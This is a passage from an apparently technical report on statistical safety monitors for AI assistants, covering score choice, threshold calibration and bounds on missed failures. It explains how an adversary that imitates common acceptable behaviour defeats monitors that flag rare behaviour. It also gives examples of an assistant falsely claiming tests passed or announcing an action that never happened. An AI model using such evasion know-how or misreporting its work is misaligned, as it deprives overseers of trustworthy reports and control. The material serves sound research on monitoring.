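Some researchers test for *typicality* instead of low density. When items have 1,000 independent measurements that each follow a bell curve, nearly all items lie about 32 standard deviations from the centre, where the density is highest. A density score would rate an item at the centre as the most normal, although acceptable items practically never occur there. A typicality test would flag that item because it flags any item whose log-density is far from the average in either direction. The test still depends on the coordinates, and it passes everything if the density is the same everywhere.

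Le Lan and Dinh also doubt the previous section's argument that a correct model of CIFAR-10 would give photographs of house numbers zero probability. They argue that adding even slight random noise to the photographs makes every image possible, so the separation may not be as clean as it looks. They suggest scoring items by the ratio of p(x) to a chosen background density, because a change of scale affects both densities in the same way and cancels out. The background then has to be an explicit guess about failures, which other people can at least see and dispute.

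### What open-set recognition adds

Ordinary classifiers have a related weakness, because they assign every input to one of the classes they were trained on. Suppose a classifier separates billing requests from technical ones with a straight line. It labels anything on the billing side as billing, even if the input is far from every request in the training data. Open-set recognition tries to build classifiers that can reject inputs that belong to none of the known classes. Liu and colleagues credit Scheirer and colleagues with formalising, in 2013, the idea of *open space*, the part of the feature space away from the training data.

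Open-space risk measures how much of it a classifier claims:

R = (accepted volume in open space)/(total accepted volume),

with both volumes taken inside some large ball around the data. Training then minimises a weighted sum of this risk and the ordinary classification error. In a disc of radius 10, let billing requests occupy an area of 20. A line through the centre accepts half the disc, an area of 157, so R is 87%. Scheirer's One-vs-Set Machine adds a second, parallel line. If that leaves a band 4 units wide, the accepted area shrinks to 78 and R to 74%. A closed region drawn tightly around the billing requests would bring it close to zero.

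This improves on a classifier that accepts half the plane. But R is a ratio of volumes, and it changes with the units for the same reason density does. An unfamiliar request that falls among the billing requests gets through even when R is zero.

The Weibull-calibrated SVM, which Scheirer and colleagues published a year later, adds extreme-value theory. This branch of statistics describes the largest values in a sample, much as the bell curve describes averages. Methods of this kind fit a curve such as

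F(y) = 1 − exp(−(y/λ)ᵏ)

to the most extreme scores only, where y is the distance beyond some starting point and λ and k set the scale and shape. This helps when a false-alarm limit is too strict for direct counting. With 10,000 calibration scores and a limit of one in 100,000, there will probably be no score beyond the right threshold, and the fitted curve has to supply it.

The extrapolation can be inaccurate. Suppose acceptable scores follow N(0,1) and we fit the simplest curve, with k = 1, to the top 1%. These scores start at 2.33 and exceed it by 0.34 on average, so the curve puts the one-in-100,000 threshold at 2.33 + 0.34 × ln 1000, or about 4.67. The true value is 4.26. If failures follow N(3,1), the error raises the miss rate from 90% to 95%. Letting k vary would probably reduce the error, but the fit would still use only acceptable scores, so it would be the same whatever the failures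 looked like. F describes only how rarely acceptable items score that high, not the probability that an item is a failure.

Liu and colleagues reviewed open-space risk, extreme-value fitting and several related methods, and found that none directly controlled the detection rate or gave a theoretical guarantee about it.

### When flagging the rarest behaviour is a mistake

The cases so far have not involved attempts to avoid detection. El-Yaniv and Nisenson give a small example in which the usual rule, flagging the rarest behaviour, is wrong even though P is known exactly. An assistant has three kinds of behaviour, with probabilities P = (0.06, 0.09, 0.85) among acceptable items, and the false-alarm limit is 10%. The third kind is too common to flag, and the first two together make up 15%, so a fixed rule can flag only one of them. The usual rule flags the first.

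Now let failures follow Q = (0.01, 0.02, 0.97).

| Rule | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always flag the first kind (the rarest) | 6% | 1% |
| Always flag the second kind | 9% | 2% |
| Flag everything with probability 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Flag the third kind with probability 11.8% | 10% | 11.4% |

Flagging the second kind catches twice as many failures as flagging the rarest. El-Yaniv and Nisenson note that the second rule's advantage doesn't depend on the exact numbers, since it catches more whenever failures are more often of the second kind than the first. Both fixed rules catch far fewer failures than the rules in the other two rows. Even a coin that ignores its input catches five times as many as the better fixed rule. This is because only the third kind, the most ordinary behaviour, is more common among failures than in acceptable traffic (the ratios q/p are 0.17,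 0.22 and 1.14). The best randomised rule therefore uses the entire false-alarm limit on that kind.

An intruder who imitates legitimate users would produce this Q. At the extreme, the intruder does only the most common thing and always gets past the usual rule. If that behaviour made up 8% of acceptable traffic, a monitor with a 10% limit could flag it every time and stop the intruder completely. But it would also flag legitimate users whenever they did the same thing, which few operators would accept.

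El-Yaniv and Nisenson also give two conditions under which the usual rule, flagging the rarest behaviour first, has the best worst-case detection rate of any fixed rule. Roughly, the adversary must be as free to use rare behaviour as common behaviour. The main condition applies when one behaviour is rarer than another among acceptable items, and some possible Q uses the rarer one less. The adversary must then also be able to choose a second Q, identical on all other behaviours, so that failures averaged over the two Qs use the rarer behaviour at least as often as the more common one. The second condition is that the adversary can swap any two equally common behaviours. The imitating intruder breaks the main condition because it never uses the rare behaviour.

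### Unusual is not the same as unacceptable

Li and colleagues object to the whole approach. The monitor is supposed to tell whether an item comes from a different distribution, but a distance score measures whether the item's features lie far from familiar ones, and a score based on a classifier's confidence measures whether the classifier is uncertain which familiar label to choose. They argue that better tuning will not make either score measure whether the item comes from a different distribution.

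Their evidence on distance comes from four image classifiers trained on ImageNet. When they restricted the Mahalanobis score to the directions in feature space that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images, its AUC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so a developer can't choose the right directions without knowing which kinds of unfamiliar input the monitor must detect.

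Confidence-based scores did badly on text. The language model BART, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, was right 96% of the time on familiar data. With the threshold set to pass 95% of familiar pairs, the scores missed more than 95% of the pairs from a second collection, SNLI, and more than 92% from a third, QNLI. Flagging 5% of pairs at random would miss 95%. The SNLI result is weaker evidence against these scores than it seems, because SNLI poses the same task with different sentences, and it isn't obvious that a monitor should flag them.

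A worse model of p(x) can also detect unfamiliar items better, as with the image generators in the previous section. Li and colleagues take familiar items from N(0,1) and unfamiliar ones from N(2,1). The correct density ranks items as more suspicious the further they are from 0 in either direction, and the AUC is 86%. Moving the model's centre far to the left makes it fit the familiar data very badly, but low density then means a large x, and the AUC rises to 92%. The Neyman-Pearson rule also ranks by x here, so no score could do better.

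Even if a safety monitor could detect perfectly whether an item comes from a different distribution, its operator still would not know whether the item is harmful. A user who asks for gardening advice in Welsh may be unlike anyone in the training data and perfectly harmless. An assistant that writes "all tests passed" without having run them is making a false report, but the monitor could miss it because that sentence is so common in software work.

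One argument for these scores is that better features help. Li and colleagues agree that training on larger and more varied data generally improves detection, but they add that the gains come slowly. Even with the largest model they tried, a linear classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar images fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUC. A more principled argument is El-Yaniv and Nisenson's theorem that no fixed rule has a better worst case than flagging the rarest behaviour when the adversary is unrestricted. But this gives the rule no advantage over other fixed rules, because they all have a worst-case detection rate of zero against such an adversary.

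The strongest reply is that developers can choose measurements on which failures would be unusual. For example, novelty alone doesn't distinguish the false announcement about the "Gym Beats" playlist from an honest report of the error. But the developer could instead measure whether the reply agrees with what the function returned, as it always does in the acceptable examples. An honest report of the error would also agree, so it would pass. The false announcement would not agree, and any of the scores in this section would flag it.

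That answers the objection for failures whose general form a developer can describe in advance, even without having seen one. It does so by building knowledge about Q into the measurements, which Le Lan and Dinh would want the developer to state openly. If the developer hadn't thought to check replies against function results, a better density estimate wouldn't help, and the lie would pass as an ordinary cheerful message.

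## Setting the threshold to limit false alarms

Once a developer has settled on a score, acceptable examples alone are enough to set t so that false alarms stay within a limit. The method works for any score, even one from a neural network that nobody understands, and it doesn't matter what shape the score distribution has:

1. Split the acceptable examples at random into a training set and a calibration set of n items.
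2. Build the score from the training set only.
3. Score the calibration items and sort the scores.
4. Set t equal to one of the highest scores, and flag new items that score above it.

The split is necessary because a score usually fits the examples it was trained on better than new ones. A threshold set on the training examples would be too low, so new acceptable items would exceed it too often.

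The developer must still choose which of the sorted scores to use as the threshold, t. (Statisticians call the k-th smallest score the k-th order statistic.) Suppose the false-alarm limit is 1%, there are n = 99 calibration scores, and the developer sets t to the highest. A new acceptable item brings the total to 100 scores from the same distribution, and each is equally likely to be the highest. The new item therefore has a 1% chance of scoring above t and being flagged.

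Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a general form of this argument. The conformal p-value of an item x is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s(x))/(n + 1).

An acceptable item has p(x) ≤ a with probability at most a, so a monitor that flags items with p(x) ≤ a keeps its false alarm rate within the limit a. With n calibration items, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a limit of 1% requires at least 99 calibration items and a limit of 0.1% requires at least 999. A p-value of 0.01 means that only about 1% of acceptable items look at least as unusual, not that the item has a 1% chance of being acceptable.

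### An average is not a guarantee for one monitor

The 1% in this example is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, but a developer has only one. Let c be the score that exactly 1% of acceptable items exceed. The monitor's false-alarm rate is above 1% if t is below c, which happens when all 99 calibration scores fall below c. Each score has a 99% chance of falling below c, so the chance that all of them do is 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%. The chance that the rate exceeds 2% is 14%. The average is still 1% because many calibration sets contain an unusually high score, and monitors calibrated on those sets raise very few false alarms.

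A developer who wants more assurance can pick t so that the chance of exceeding the limit is small. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, give the formula. If t is the k-th smallest of n calibration scores, the probability that the false-alarm rate exceeds a is at most

v(k) = Σⱼ₌ₖⁿ C(n, j)(1 − a)ʲaⁿ⁻ʲ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. This is the probability that at least k of the n calibration scores fall below the true cut-off. The developer chooses an acceptable risk δ, often 5%, and uses the smallest k for which v(k) ≤ δ.

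Even the highest score may not be enough. Since v(n) = (1 − a)ⁿ, the method needs

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − a).

For 95% confidence, a limit of 5% needs 59 calibration items, a limit of 1% needs 299, and a limit of 0.1% needs 2,995.

Choosing the lowest t that keeps the share of flagged calibration items within the limit often produces a false-alarm rate above the limit. When Tong and colleagues simulated this method 1,000 times, with a limit of 5% and about 500 acceptable items each time, only about half of the resulting classifiers had false-alarm rates within the limit. The threshold in the first section, with 100 of 10,000 scores above it, has the same weakness. A threshold set that way will have a false-alarm rate above 1% slightly more than half the time, but with so many calibration items the rate will usually be between 0.8% and 1.2%.

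*Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (Deng, 2026) applied the high-confidence method to photographs of manufactured parts. With 150 defect-free photographs for calibration, the lowest false-alarm limit Deng could support with 95% confidence was 1.98%. For a limit of 1%, the confidence was at most 78%. Deng used a limit of 10% instead, and one of six runs on photographs of magnetic tiles still had a false-alarm rate of 12.3%. This is consistent with the guarantee, which allows up to 5% of calibration sets to give a rate above the limit.

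The extra confidence causes more misses, especially when n is small. Suppose acceptable scores follow N(0,1), failure scores follow N(3,1), and the developer wants 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 1%. The table gives medians over the possible calibration sets.

| Calibration items | Scores allowed above t | Median false-alarm rate | Median miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0.23% | 43% |
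| 1,000 | 4 | 0.47% | 34% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.84% | 27% |
| P known exactly | – | 1% | 25% |

A larger set of acceptable data can therefore reduce misses, because the developer needs a smaller safety margin. But the developer can't calculate the last column without knowing Q.

Deng's proof also covers tied scores, which are common when a monitor gives whole-number ratings, say from 0 to 10. But ties can make the monitor useless. If more than 1% of acceptable items get a 10, t will almost always be 10, and at that threshold the monitor never raises an alarm.

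### How many of the alarms are false

When failures are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. If one conversation in 100,000 is a failure, a million conversations contain ten failures. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate flags about 10,000 acceptable conversations, so 99.9% of its alarms are false even if it catches every failure.

Operators who have to review every alarm may care more about the share of alarms that are false, whose expected value is the *false discovery rate*. Bates and colleagues show how to limit this rate by applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to conformal p-values. Given a batch of m items and a limit f on the false discovery rate, the procedure sorts the p-values, finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest is at most r·f/m, and flags the r items with the smallest p-values. It needs no examples of failures. The p-values all depend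 on the same calibration set, but Bates and colleagues proved that the false discovery rate still stays within the limit.

It does cause problems in some other tests. Suppose an operator wants to know whether a batch contains any failures, and combines the p-values with Fisher's test, which adds their logarithms. If the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, a test with an intended false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of about 20% on average. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is at least 72%. An unrepresentative calibration set shifts all the p-values in the same direction, which can cause a false alarm.

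The limit on the false discovery rate again holds only on average over calibration sets. For a stronger guarantee, Bates and colleagues raise the p-values enough that, with 90% confidence, they are valid at every threshold at once. A developer can then choose the threshold after seeing the scores. In tests on several standard datasets with a 20% limit on the false discovery rate, raising the p-values lowered the average detection rate from 68% to 61% for credit-card fraud and from 42% to 10% for handwritten digits.

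Very rare failures are still hard to flag because, with n calibration items, no p-value can be lower than 1/(n + 1). If failures make up one item in 100,000 and the false-discovery limit is 10%, the developer needs about 900,000 calibration items before the procedure can be expected to flag anything, even if every failure scores higher than every calibration item.

### Neyman-Pearson classification

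When P and Q are known, the Neyman-Pearson lemma gives the rule with the lowest miss rate within a false-alarm limit. *Neyman-Pearson classification* is the problem of finding such a rule when the developer has only examples from the two distributions. Scott and Nowak (2005), in *A Neyman–Pearson Approach to Statistical Learning*, start from a family of possible rules. They keep the rules whose false-alarm rate on the training data is at most the limit plus a small allowance, and choose the one that misses the fewest training failures. With enough examples of both kinds, the chosen rule is very likely to be close to the best in the family on both error rates.

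This approach doesn't require the developer to decide how many false alarms are worth one miss. Scott and Nowak suggest setting *a* to match the resources available for reviewing alarms. For example, if an assistant has 100,000 acceptable conversations a day and its reviewers have time for 500 false alarms, *a* is 0.5%.

Tong and colleagues use a simpler method that works with any classifier that produces a score. They train the classifier on failures and half of the acceptable examples, then set t on the other half with the formula above. The false-alarm guarantee depends only on the held-out acceptable examples. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that the guarantee requires no minimum amount of training data, which affects only how good the score is and therefore how many failures are missed. A developer could train the classifier on three failures, or replace its scores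 with random numbers, and the guarantee would still hold.

Once the score is fixed, choosing t doesn't require failures either. The lowest permitted threshold gives the fewest misses whatever Q is, because raising a threshold can never catch more failures. But the developer needs information about Q to choose between scores, because a score that ranks failures as ordinary can pass calibration as easily as a good one. Tong and colleagues therefore say they can't prove that their method minimizes misses without assumptions about the distributions.

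### Monitoring a conversation as it unfolds

A monitor that checks a conversation after every message has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each check has a 1% false-alarm rate and the checks are independent, the monitor will flag 39% of acceptable 50-message conversations.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts false alarms per conversation. Its monitor compares every score with the same threshold and raises an alarm the first time a score crosses it. In this report's notation, a conversation triggers an alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds t, so a developer can set t as before, using the highest score from each acceptable calibration conversation.

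Schirmer and colleagues tested one threshold that limits false alarms on average and another that does so with high confidence. The first is the lowest t for which (nF + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ a, where F is the share of the n acceptable calibration conversations that the monitor flags at threshold t. With 99 conversations and a limit of 1%, F must be zero, so t is again the highest score.

In one experiment, the monitor had to detect wrong answers to mathematics problems while a model was still working through its solution, and in two others it had to detect harmful replies. Both thresholds kept false alarms within the limit in every experiment. A more complicated rival method exceeded false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% on answers from the model Mistral-7B. That method's guarantee relies on an estimate of the ratio between the score distributions of correct and incorrect answers, and errors in the estimate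 may explain the excess.

Detection depended much more on the score. On FineHarm, a collection of single exchanges, a scoring model trained for that task caught nearly all the harmful replies. On conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful answers, detection with the general-purpose guard model Llama Guard stayed below 80%. For mathematics, Schirmer and colleagues also replaced the specialised scoring model with the probabilities that Mistral-7B assigned to its own words, which required almost no extra computation. This change reduced detection from over 90% to around 50% at a false-alarm limit of about 30%. Few operators could tolerate so many false alarms, so these results are more useful for comparing scores than for predicting detection at a limit of 1%.

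These results also give little evidence of how well the false-alarm limit would hold in deployment, because Schirmer and colleagues assume that the calibration and deployment data come from the same distribution.

### When acceptable traffic changes

All of these guarantees depend on that assumption. In the bell-curve example, a threshold of 2.33 keeps false alarms to 1%, but the rate rises to 9% if the mean acceptable score later increases by 1. Real shifts can raise the rate far more. One of Feng and colleagues' monitors, calibrated to a 1% false-alarm rate, flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations in Swahili.

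Operators are likely to respond by raising the threshold. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) warns that this also reduces detection, and can make the monitor less safe than an ordinary classifier trained on known failures. Suppose failures still follow N(3,1) after the shift. To bring false alarms back to 1%, the operator has to raise t to 3.33, which increases the miss rate from 25% to 63%.

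A detector's actual false-alarm rate can be far from the intended one. In *Auditing Frozen-Encoder Anomaly Detection Across Mechanical Systems*, Sánchez Andreu (2026) re-examined his earlier experiments on detecting machine faults in vibration recordings from three machine runs. He had set each threshold so that about 0.1% of the reference data exceeded it. On other recordings from normal operation, one detector's false-alarm rates were 0.05%, 0.5% and 16.58% in the three runs, and a second detector's ranged from 2.05% to 4.57%. The earlier version of the paper had compared the two as if they had the same false-alarm rate, which greatly exaggerated the first detector's advantage in one run.

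A change in the machines' normal vibration may explain some of this, but the calibration was also flawed. Sánchez Andreu set the thresholds on the same 120 recordings that he used to fit the detectors. He also cut each recording into 31 overlapping windows, so the 3,720 scores were far from independent. Deng recommends calibrating on independent units, such as production batches, when the images within each unit resemble one another. If we count recordings instead of windows, 120 are too few to support a false-alarm limit below about 2.5% with 95% confidence, even with a proper split. An AI monitor calibrated on 10,000 messages from only 200 users has the same problem.

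Operators can watch for such changes. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) proposes comparing the distribution of recent scores with the one at calibration and warning the operator when the largest gap between the two cumulative curves becomes too wide. The paper also tests adapting the classifier automatically after a warning, but that step has no guarantee and often failed. The operator also can't tell from unlabeled scores whether acceptable traffic has changed or failures have become more common.

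The safer response is to calibrate again on recent traffic, but someone has to check that the new examples are acceptable. If one item in 1,000 is an unnoticed failure, a calibration set of 299 has a 26% chance of containing at least one. When t is the highest calibration score, a single high-scoring failure can become the threshold, and the monitor then lets through everything that scores lower.

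### Separate thresholds for groups of traffic

False-alarm rates can also rise when the kinds of acceptable traffic stay the same but their proportions change. In an example from *Uniform Calibration of Anomaly Detectors with Multiple Sub-Classes for Robust Performance* (Keevers, 2020), 97% of acceptable items follow N(0,1) and 3% follow N(8,1). A monitor that flags the rarest 5% of values can flag nearly all of the smaller group and only about 2% of the larger one. If the smaller group grows to 30% of traffic, the overall false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 31%.

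Keevers addresses this by building and calibrating a detector for each group and flagging an item only if every detector flags it. The monitor can therefore flag an acceptable item only if the detector for that item's group flags it, which happens with probability at most a. This limit holds however the proportions of the groups change. In a simulation with two groups, a single threshold produced more than twice the intended false-alarm rate when the proportions became very uneven, while the combined detector stayed below its limit.

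However, a failure can get through by resembling any one of the groups. Keevers trained ten detectors on handwritten digits, one for each digit, and calibrated each to flag about 20% of the images of its own digit. He then removed one detector at a time and tested whether the other nine would flag the missing digit. They flagged at least 77% of the images for each of seven digits, but only 29% of the nines, 24% of the sevens and 1% of the ones. The detectors for other digits may have learned to reproduce straight lines, which is all that a typical 1 contains.

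An operator who knows each item's group, such as its language, can avoid this problem by applying only that group's threshold. But each group then needs its own calibration set. To be 95% confident that a given language stays within a 1% limit, the developer needs 299 acceptable examples in that language, or 5,980 for twenty languages. There may still be a 64% chance that at least one language exceeds its limit. To be 95% confident about all twenty at once, the developer needs 597 examples per language, or 11,940 in total. Someone also has to decide what counts as a group, and these thresholds offer no guarantee for a language that was left out.

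Keeping one threshold and checking it on each group takes less work than setting a separate threshold for each. Cui, Meng and Tang (2026) do this in *NormDetect* for detectors of AI-written text, where a false alarm means accusing a human writer. They set one threshold per detector on 3,000 human-written documents from eight sources, such as news, recipes and reviews, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. They then tested it on 7,521 other human-written documents and required 95% confidence that the rate was at most 1% for every source.

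One detector, RADAR, flagged only two of the 7,521 documents but still failed the test. Both were among the 521 reviews, and two false alarms in 521 are compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 1.2%. The sample was too small to show whether RADAR was unfair to reviewers. Cui and colleagues also tested a method that sets a separate threshold for each range of text lengths. It caught 46.7% of 600 AI-written documents, while a single threshold on the same score caught 50.5%.

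Their test allows ten times the intended false-alarm rate. To confirm a rate of at most 0.1% for each source with the same confidence, they would have needed at least 2,995 human-written documents per source, or about 24,000 in total, with no false alarms.

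## Bounding the miss rate by an assumption about the unseen failures

A threshold set only on acceptable examples can limit false alarms but not misses, because the miss rate depends on what the failures look like. To limit misses, a developer has to assume something about Q, the distribution of failures. The assumption can be fairly weak and may be easier to defend than a guess at Q itself, but acceptable examples alone can never confirm it.

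### Failures that are not too concentrated

Suppose a developer chooses a reference distribution μ that is easy to sample, such as points spread evenly over a range of measurements. The developer then assumes that Q puts at most C times as much probability as μ on any region. If A is the region that the monitor accepts, the miss rate is Q(A), so

miss rate ≤ C · μ(A).

The developer can estimate μ(A) by drawing items from μ and running the monitor on them. If the monitor accepts 0.2% of the draws and C is 50, it misses at most 10% of failures.

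Assuming C = 50 means assuming that one in fifty draws from μ could have come from Q and the rest from some other distribution, so 2% of the draws are in effect failures. The monitor accepts only 0.2% of all draws, so even if every draw it accepted were a failure, it would let through only a tenth of the failures.

*Learning Efficient Anomaly Detectors from K-NN Graphs* (Qian, Root and Saligrama, 2015) uses this bound with ordinary volume as μ. Among regions that hold enough acceptable items, the minimum-volume set has the smallest bound. This justifies the minimum-volume set better than assuming evenly spread failures does, because it allows failures to cluster to some extent. In the earlier example with two measurements, the ellipse covered 4.3% of the square, so its miss rate is at most 22% if C is 5, but the bound reaches 100% when C is about 23.

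Estimating μ(A) precisely enough takes more draws as C grows. Even if the monitor accepts none of the draws, the developer needs about 30C of them to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 10%. That is 1,500 draws for C = 50. But if failures are confined to half the range of each of 20 measurements, C is at least 2²⁰, and the developer needs over 30 million draws. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) similarly notes that training classifiers against uniform noise takes massive numbers of samples to fill a high-dimensional space.

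Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, use a weaker assumption, which they apply to traffic as a whole. Applied to Q, it would read

Q(S) ≤ μ(S)^(1/q)/σ for every region S,

with known constants q ≥ 1 and σ between 0 and 1. Setting q = 1 gives the earlier assumption, with C = 1/σ. Setting q = 2 allows failures to be far more concentrated in small regions, and the bound then improves more slowly as the accepted region shrinks. With σ = 1/2 and μ(A) = 0.2%, it is 8.9%, and halving it requires a μ(A) four times smaller.

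Failures found later can refute the assumption. For example, if a region holds 0.1% of μ but 20% of the failures found, C would have to be at least 200. A jailbreak that works can easily concentrate failures like this, because people copy it. If one text makes up 30% of failures and μ gives it a probability of one in a billion, C is at least 300 million.

C also depends on how the developer measures items, as Le Lan and Dinh's argument about densities would suggest. Suppose failures are replies of 10 to 20 words, spread evenly over that range, and μ covers lengths from 1 to 10,000 words. C has to be about 1,000 if μ is spread evenly over word counts, but only about 18 if μ is spread evenly over the logarithm of the length. Both values are correct, so a developer who says "failures aren't very concentrated" has to specify which μ they are using.

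### Failures that do not resemble acceptable behaviour

The adversary in the unrestricted game could choose Q = P, which reduced the best monitor to a coin. El-Yaniv and Nisenson also study a restricted game in which Q has to differ from P by some minimum amount. They measure the difference by a divergence, such as

D(Q‖P) = Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/pᵢ),

which is zero when Q = P and grows as failures favour behaviour that is rare among acceptable items. The adversary must choose a Q for which D(Q‖P) is at least some floor Λ, measured in bits.

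The order of P and Q matters. The reverse divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ), is infinite if acceptable items use some behaviour that failures never use. An adversary could therefore make every failure use the most common acceptable behaviour and still satisfy any floor on D(P‖Q). A floor on D(Q‖P) rules this out, because such failures have a low D(Q‖P). For example, if the most common behaviour makes up 90% of acceptable traffic, their D(Q‖P) is only 0.15 bits.

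The adversary still has infinitely many Qs to choose from, but El-Yaniv and Nisenson show how to find the best monitor by considering only a few of them:

1. Group together behaviours that are equally common in acceptable traffic, and give each group a single flagging probability.
2. Unless the monitor is so weak that a single behaviour already defeats it, the worst Q uses at most two behaviours. When it uses two, one is rare enough to exceed the floor on its own, and the other is too common to reach it.
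3. For each such pair, find the mixture whose divergence is exactly Λ. If it puts a share w of failures on the rare behaviour, the detection rate is w·r(rare) + (1 − w)·r(common), where r is the flagging probability.
4. Choose the flagging probabilities that make the lowest of these detection rates, z, as high as possible while keeping within the false-alarm limit.

The last step is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The best achievable miss rate is 1 − z.

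Consider again the assistant whose acceptable traffic falls into four kinds, making up 90%, 9%, 0.9% and 0.1%, with a false-alarm limit of 1%. The best fixed monitor always flags the two rarest kinds. The linear program gives these worst-case miss rates:

| Floor on D(Q‖P) | Best fixed monitor | Best randomised monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 100% | 91% |
| 5 bits | 62% | 59% |
| 7 bits | 32% | 30% |

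If all the failures are of the 9% kind, their divergence is 3.5 bits. A floor of 3 bits allows this, and the fixed monitor misses them all because it never flags that kind. A floor of 5 bits rules it out, so the adversary must mix in rarer behaviour, which the monitor can catch.

El-Yaniv and Nisenson compared fixed and randomised monitors on a larger scale, with 50 possible behaviours and a false-alarm limit of 5%. For each value of the floor, they generated 50 acceptable distributions at random, and they repeated this with bell-shaped distributions. Both types of monitor did badly when the floor was low. As the floor rose, randomised monitors had much lower worst-case miss rates, until it was high enough for fixed monitors to match them. El-Yaniv and Nisenson report similar results for other numbers of behaviours and other false-alarm limits. They tried but failed to find a formula for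 the best miss rate.

Even a fairly high floor on D(Q‖P) can fail to improve the guaranteed detection rate. In one of their examples, acceptable traffic has sixteen rare behaviours at 5% each and one common behaviour at 20%. The false-alarm limit is 20%, and D(Q‖P) cannot exceed 4.3 bits. With a floor of 3.2 bits, no monitor can guarantee a detection rate above 20%, which the coin achieves by flagging at random.

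This is because the adversary can put 80% of failures on whichever rare behaviour the monitor flags least, and 20% on the common one. This Q has a divergence of exactly 3.2 bits. Its detection rate is 0.8 times the lowest flagging probability among the rare behaviours, plus 0.2 times that of the common one. The false-alarm rate is the same sum with the average over the rare behaviours instead of the lowest, so the detection rate can't exceed it. The failures are very unlike acceptable traffic, but the size of the divergence doesn't identify which of the sixteen rare behaviours the monitor should flag.

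Nobody can measure D(Q‖P) without examples of failures. El-Yaniv and Nisenson suggest that assuming a floor on it is reasonable when the adversary cannot observe legitimate users. That may be true of some intruders, but probably not of someone attacking a public chatbot. The floor must also hold for the data the monitor receives. Grouping items or reducing them to a score can lower the divergence but never raise it. For example, two distributions of whole conversations may differ by many bits while the distributions of their last messages are identical.

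### Failures at a distance

Garov and Chaudhuri assume that every failure lies more than some known distance τ from every possible acceptable item. Their learner accepts a new item if it lies within τ of at least one acceptable example, and flags it otherwise. Under the assumption, no failure can be that close, so the monitor misses no failures, however few examples it has.

More data reduce false alarms. An acceptable item sets off an alarm when no example lies near it, so the examples have to cover the space that acceptable items occupy. Garov and Chaudhuri's proof divides this space into small cubes, each narrow enough that one example covers the whole cube. If no two acceptable items are more than R apart and each item has n measurements, the number of cubes M is less than (2√n·R/τ)ⁿ. With

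N = (M/ε) ln(M/ε)

examples, the false-alarm rate is at most ε with probability at least 1 − ε. The table shows what this requires when R is ten times τ and ε is 1%.

| Measurements per item | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 |
| 2 | 900,000 |
| 3 | 63 million |
| 5 | 420 billion |
| 10 | 5 × 10²¹ |

These numbers are enough for any distribution that meets the assumptions, but real data may need far fewer examples because they often fill only a small part of the space. A developer can check this on a sample. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (Maurer, 2022) shows how to estimate the probability that a new item lies farther than a distance r from every example in the sample, which is the false-alarm rate of a monitor that accepts everything within r of an example.

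One of Maurer's methods goes through the examples in order and counts how many of the last m lie farther than r from all earlier ones. Let T be that count divided by m. With 95% confidence, the false-alarm rate is at most 2T + 8.6/m, whatever the number of measurements. If 10 of the last 5,000 examples are isolated, the limit is 0.57%. The finished monitor can still use all the examples, whereas a separate calibration set would have to be held back.

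The developer can choose r from acceptable data but can't learn τ from it. If r is at most τ, the monitor catches every failure. If r has to be larger to keep false alarms down, as is likely in high dimensions, the monitor may let some through. Suppose items have 1,000 independent measurements, each following a bell curve with standard deviation 1. Even with 10,000 examples, a new acceptable item is typically about 41 units from its nearest neighbour, so r must be at least that large. A failure that copies one of the examples but changes a single measurement by 20 standard deviations is only 20 units from that example, so it gets through.

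Garov and Chaudhuri also show that without the limit R, no fixed number of examples is enough. Acceptable items could form more separate clusters than there are examples, and the learner can't tell an unseen acceptable cluster from a cluster of failures. A learner can still succeed eventually, but nobody can say in advance how much data it will need.

A limit on how sharply the density of failures changes from place to place can replace the fixed distance τ. If failures never occur where acceptable items do, and their density can rise only gradually, there can't be many failures close to an acceptable item. The learner then accepts small regions around its examples and misses a few failures, whereas the original learner missed none.

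None of these versions holds when failures lie among ordinary items. *Algorithmic Frameworks for the Detection of High Density Anomalies* (2020) classifies anomalies partly by where they lie. Some types are always isolated, some may be isolated or inside a cluster, and one always lies among other cases. The false announcement about the "Gym Beats" playlist lies inside a cluster if the monitor reads only the last message.

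### Acceptable behaviour of a known shape

Sometimes a developer knows the form of the rule that separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour, but not its details. Suppose an agent's purchases are acceptable if the price and the time of day each fall within a fixed range. On a plot of price against time, acceptable purchases fill a rectangle, and every failure lies outside it. The developer can set the monitor to flag any purchase outside the smallest rectangle that contains all the examples of acceptable purchases. That rectangle lies inside the true one, so the monitor misses no failures. About 1,750 examples are enough to keep false alarms below 1% with 95% confidence.

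The general method is to accept an item only if every rule that fits the examples would accept it. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 1989 result that settles when this works. The family of possible rules, together with every region where several of them overlap, must have a finite VC dimension. Rectangles meet this condition because the overlap of rectangles is itself a rectangle.

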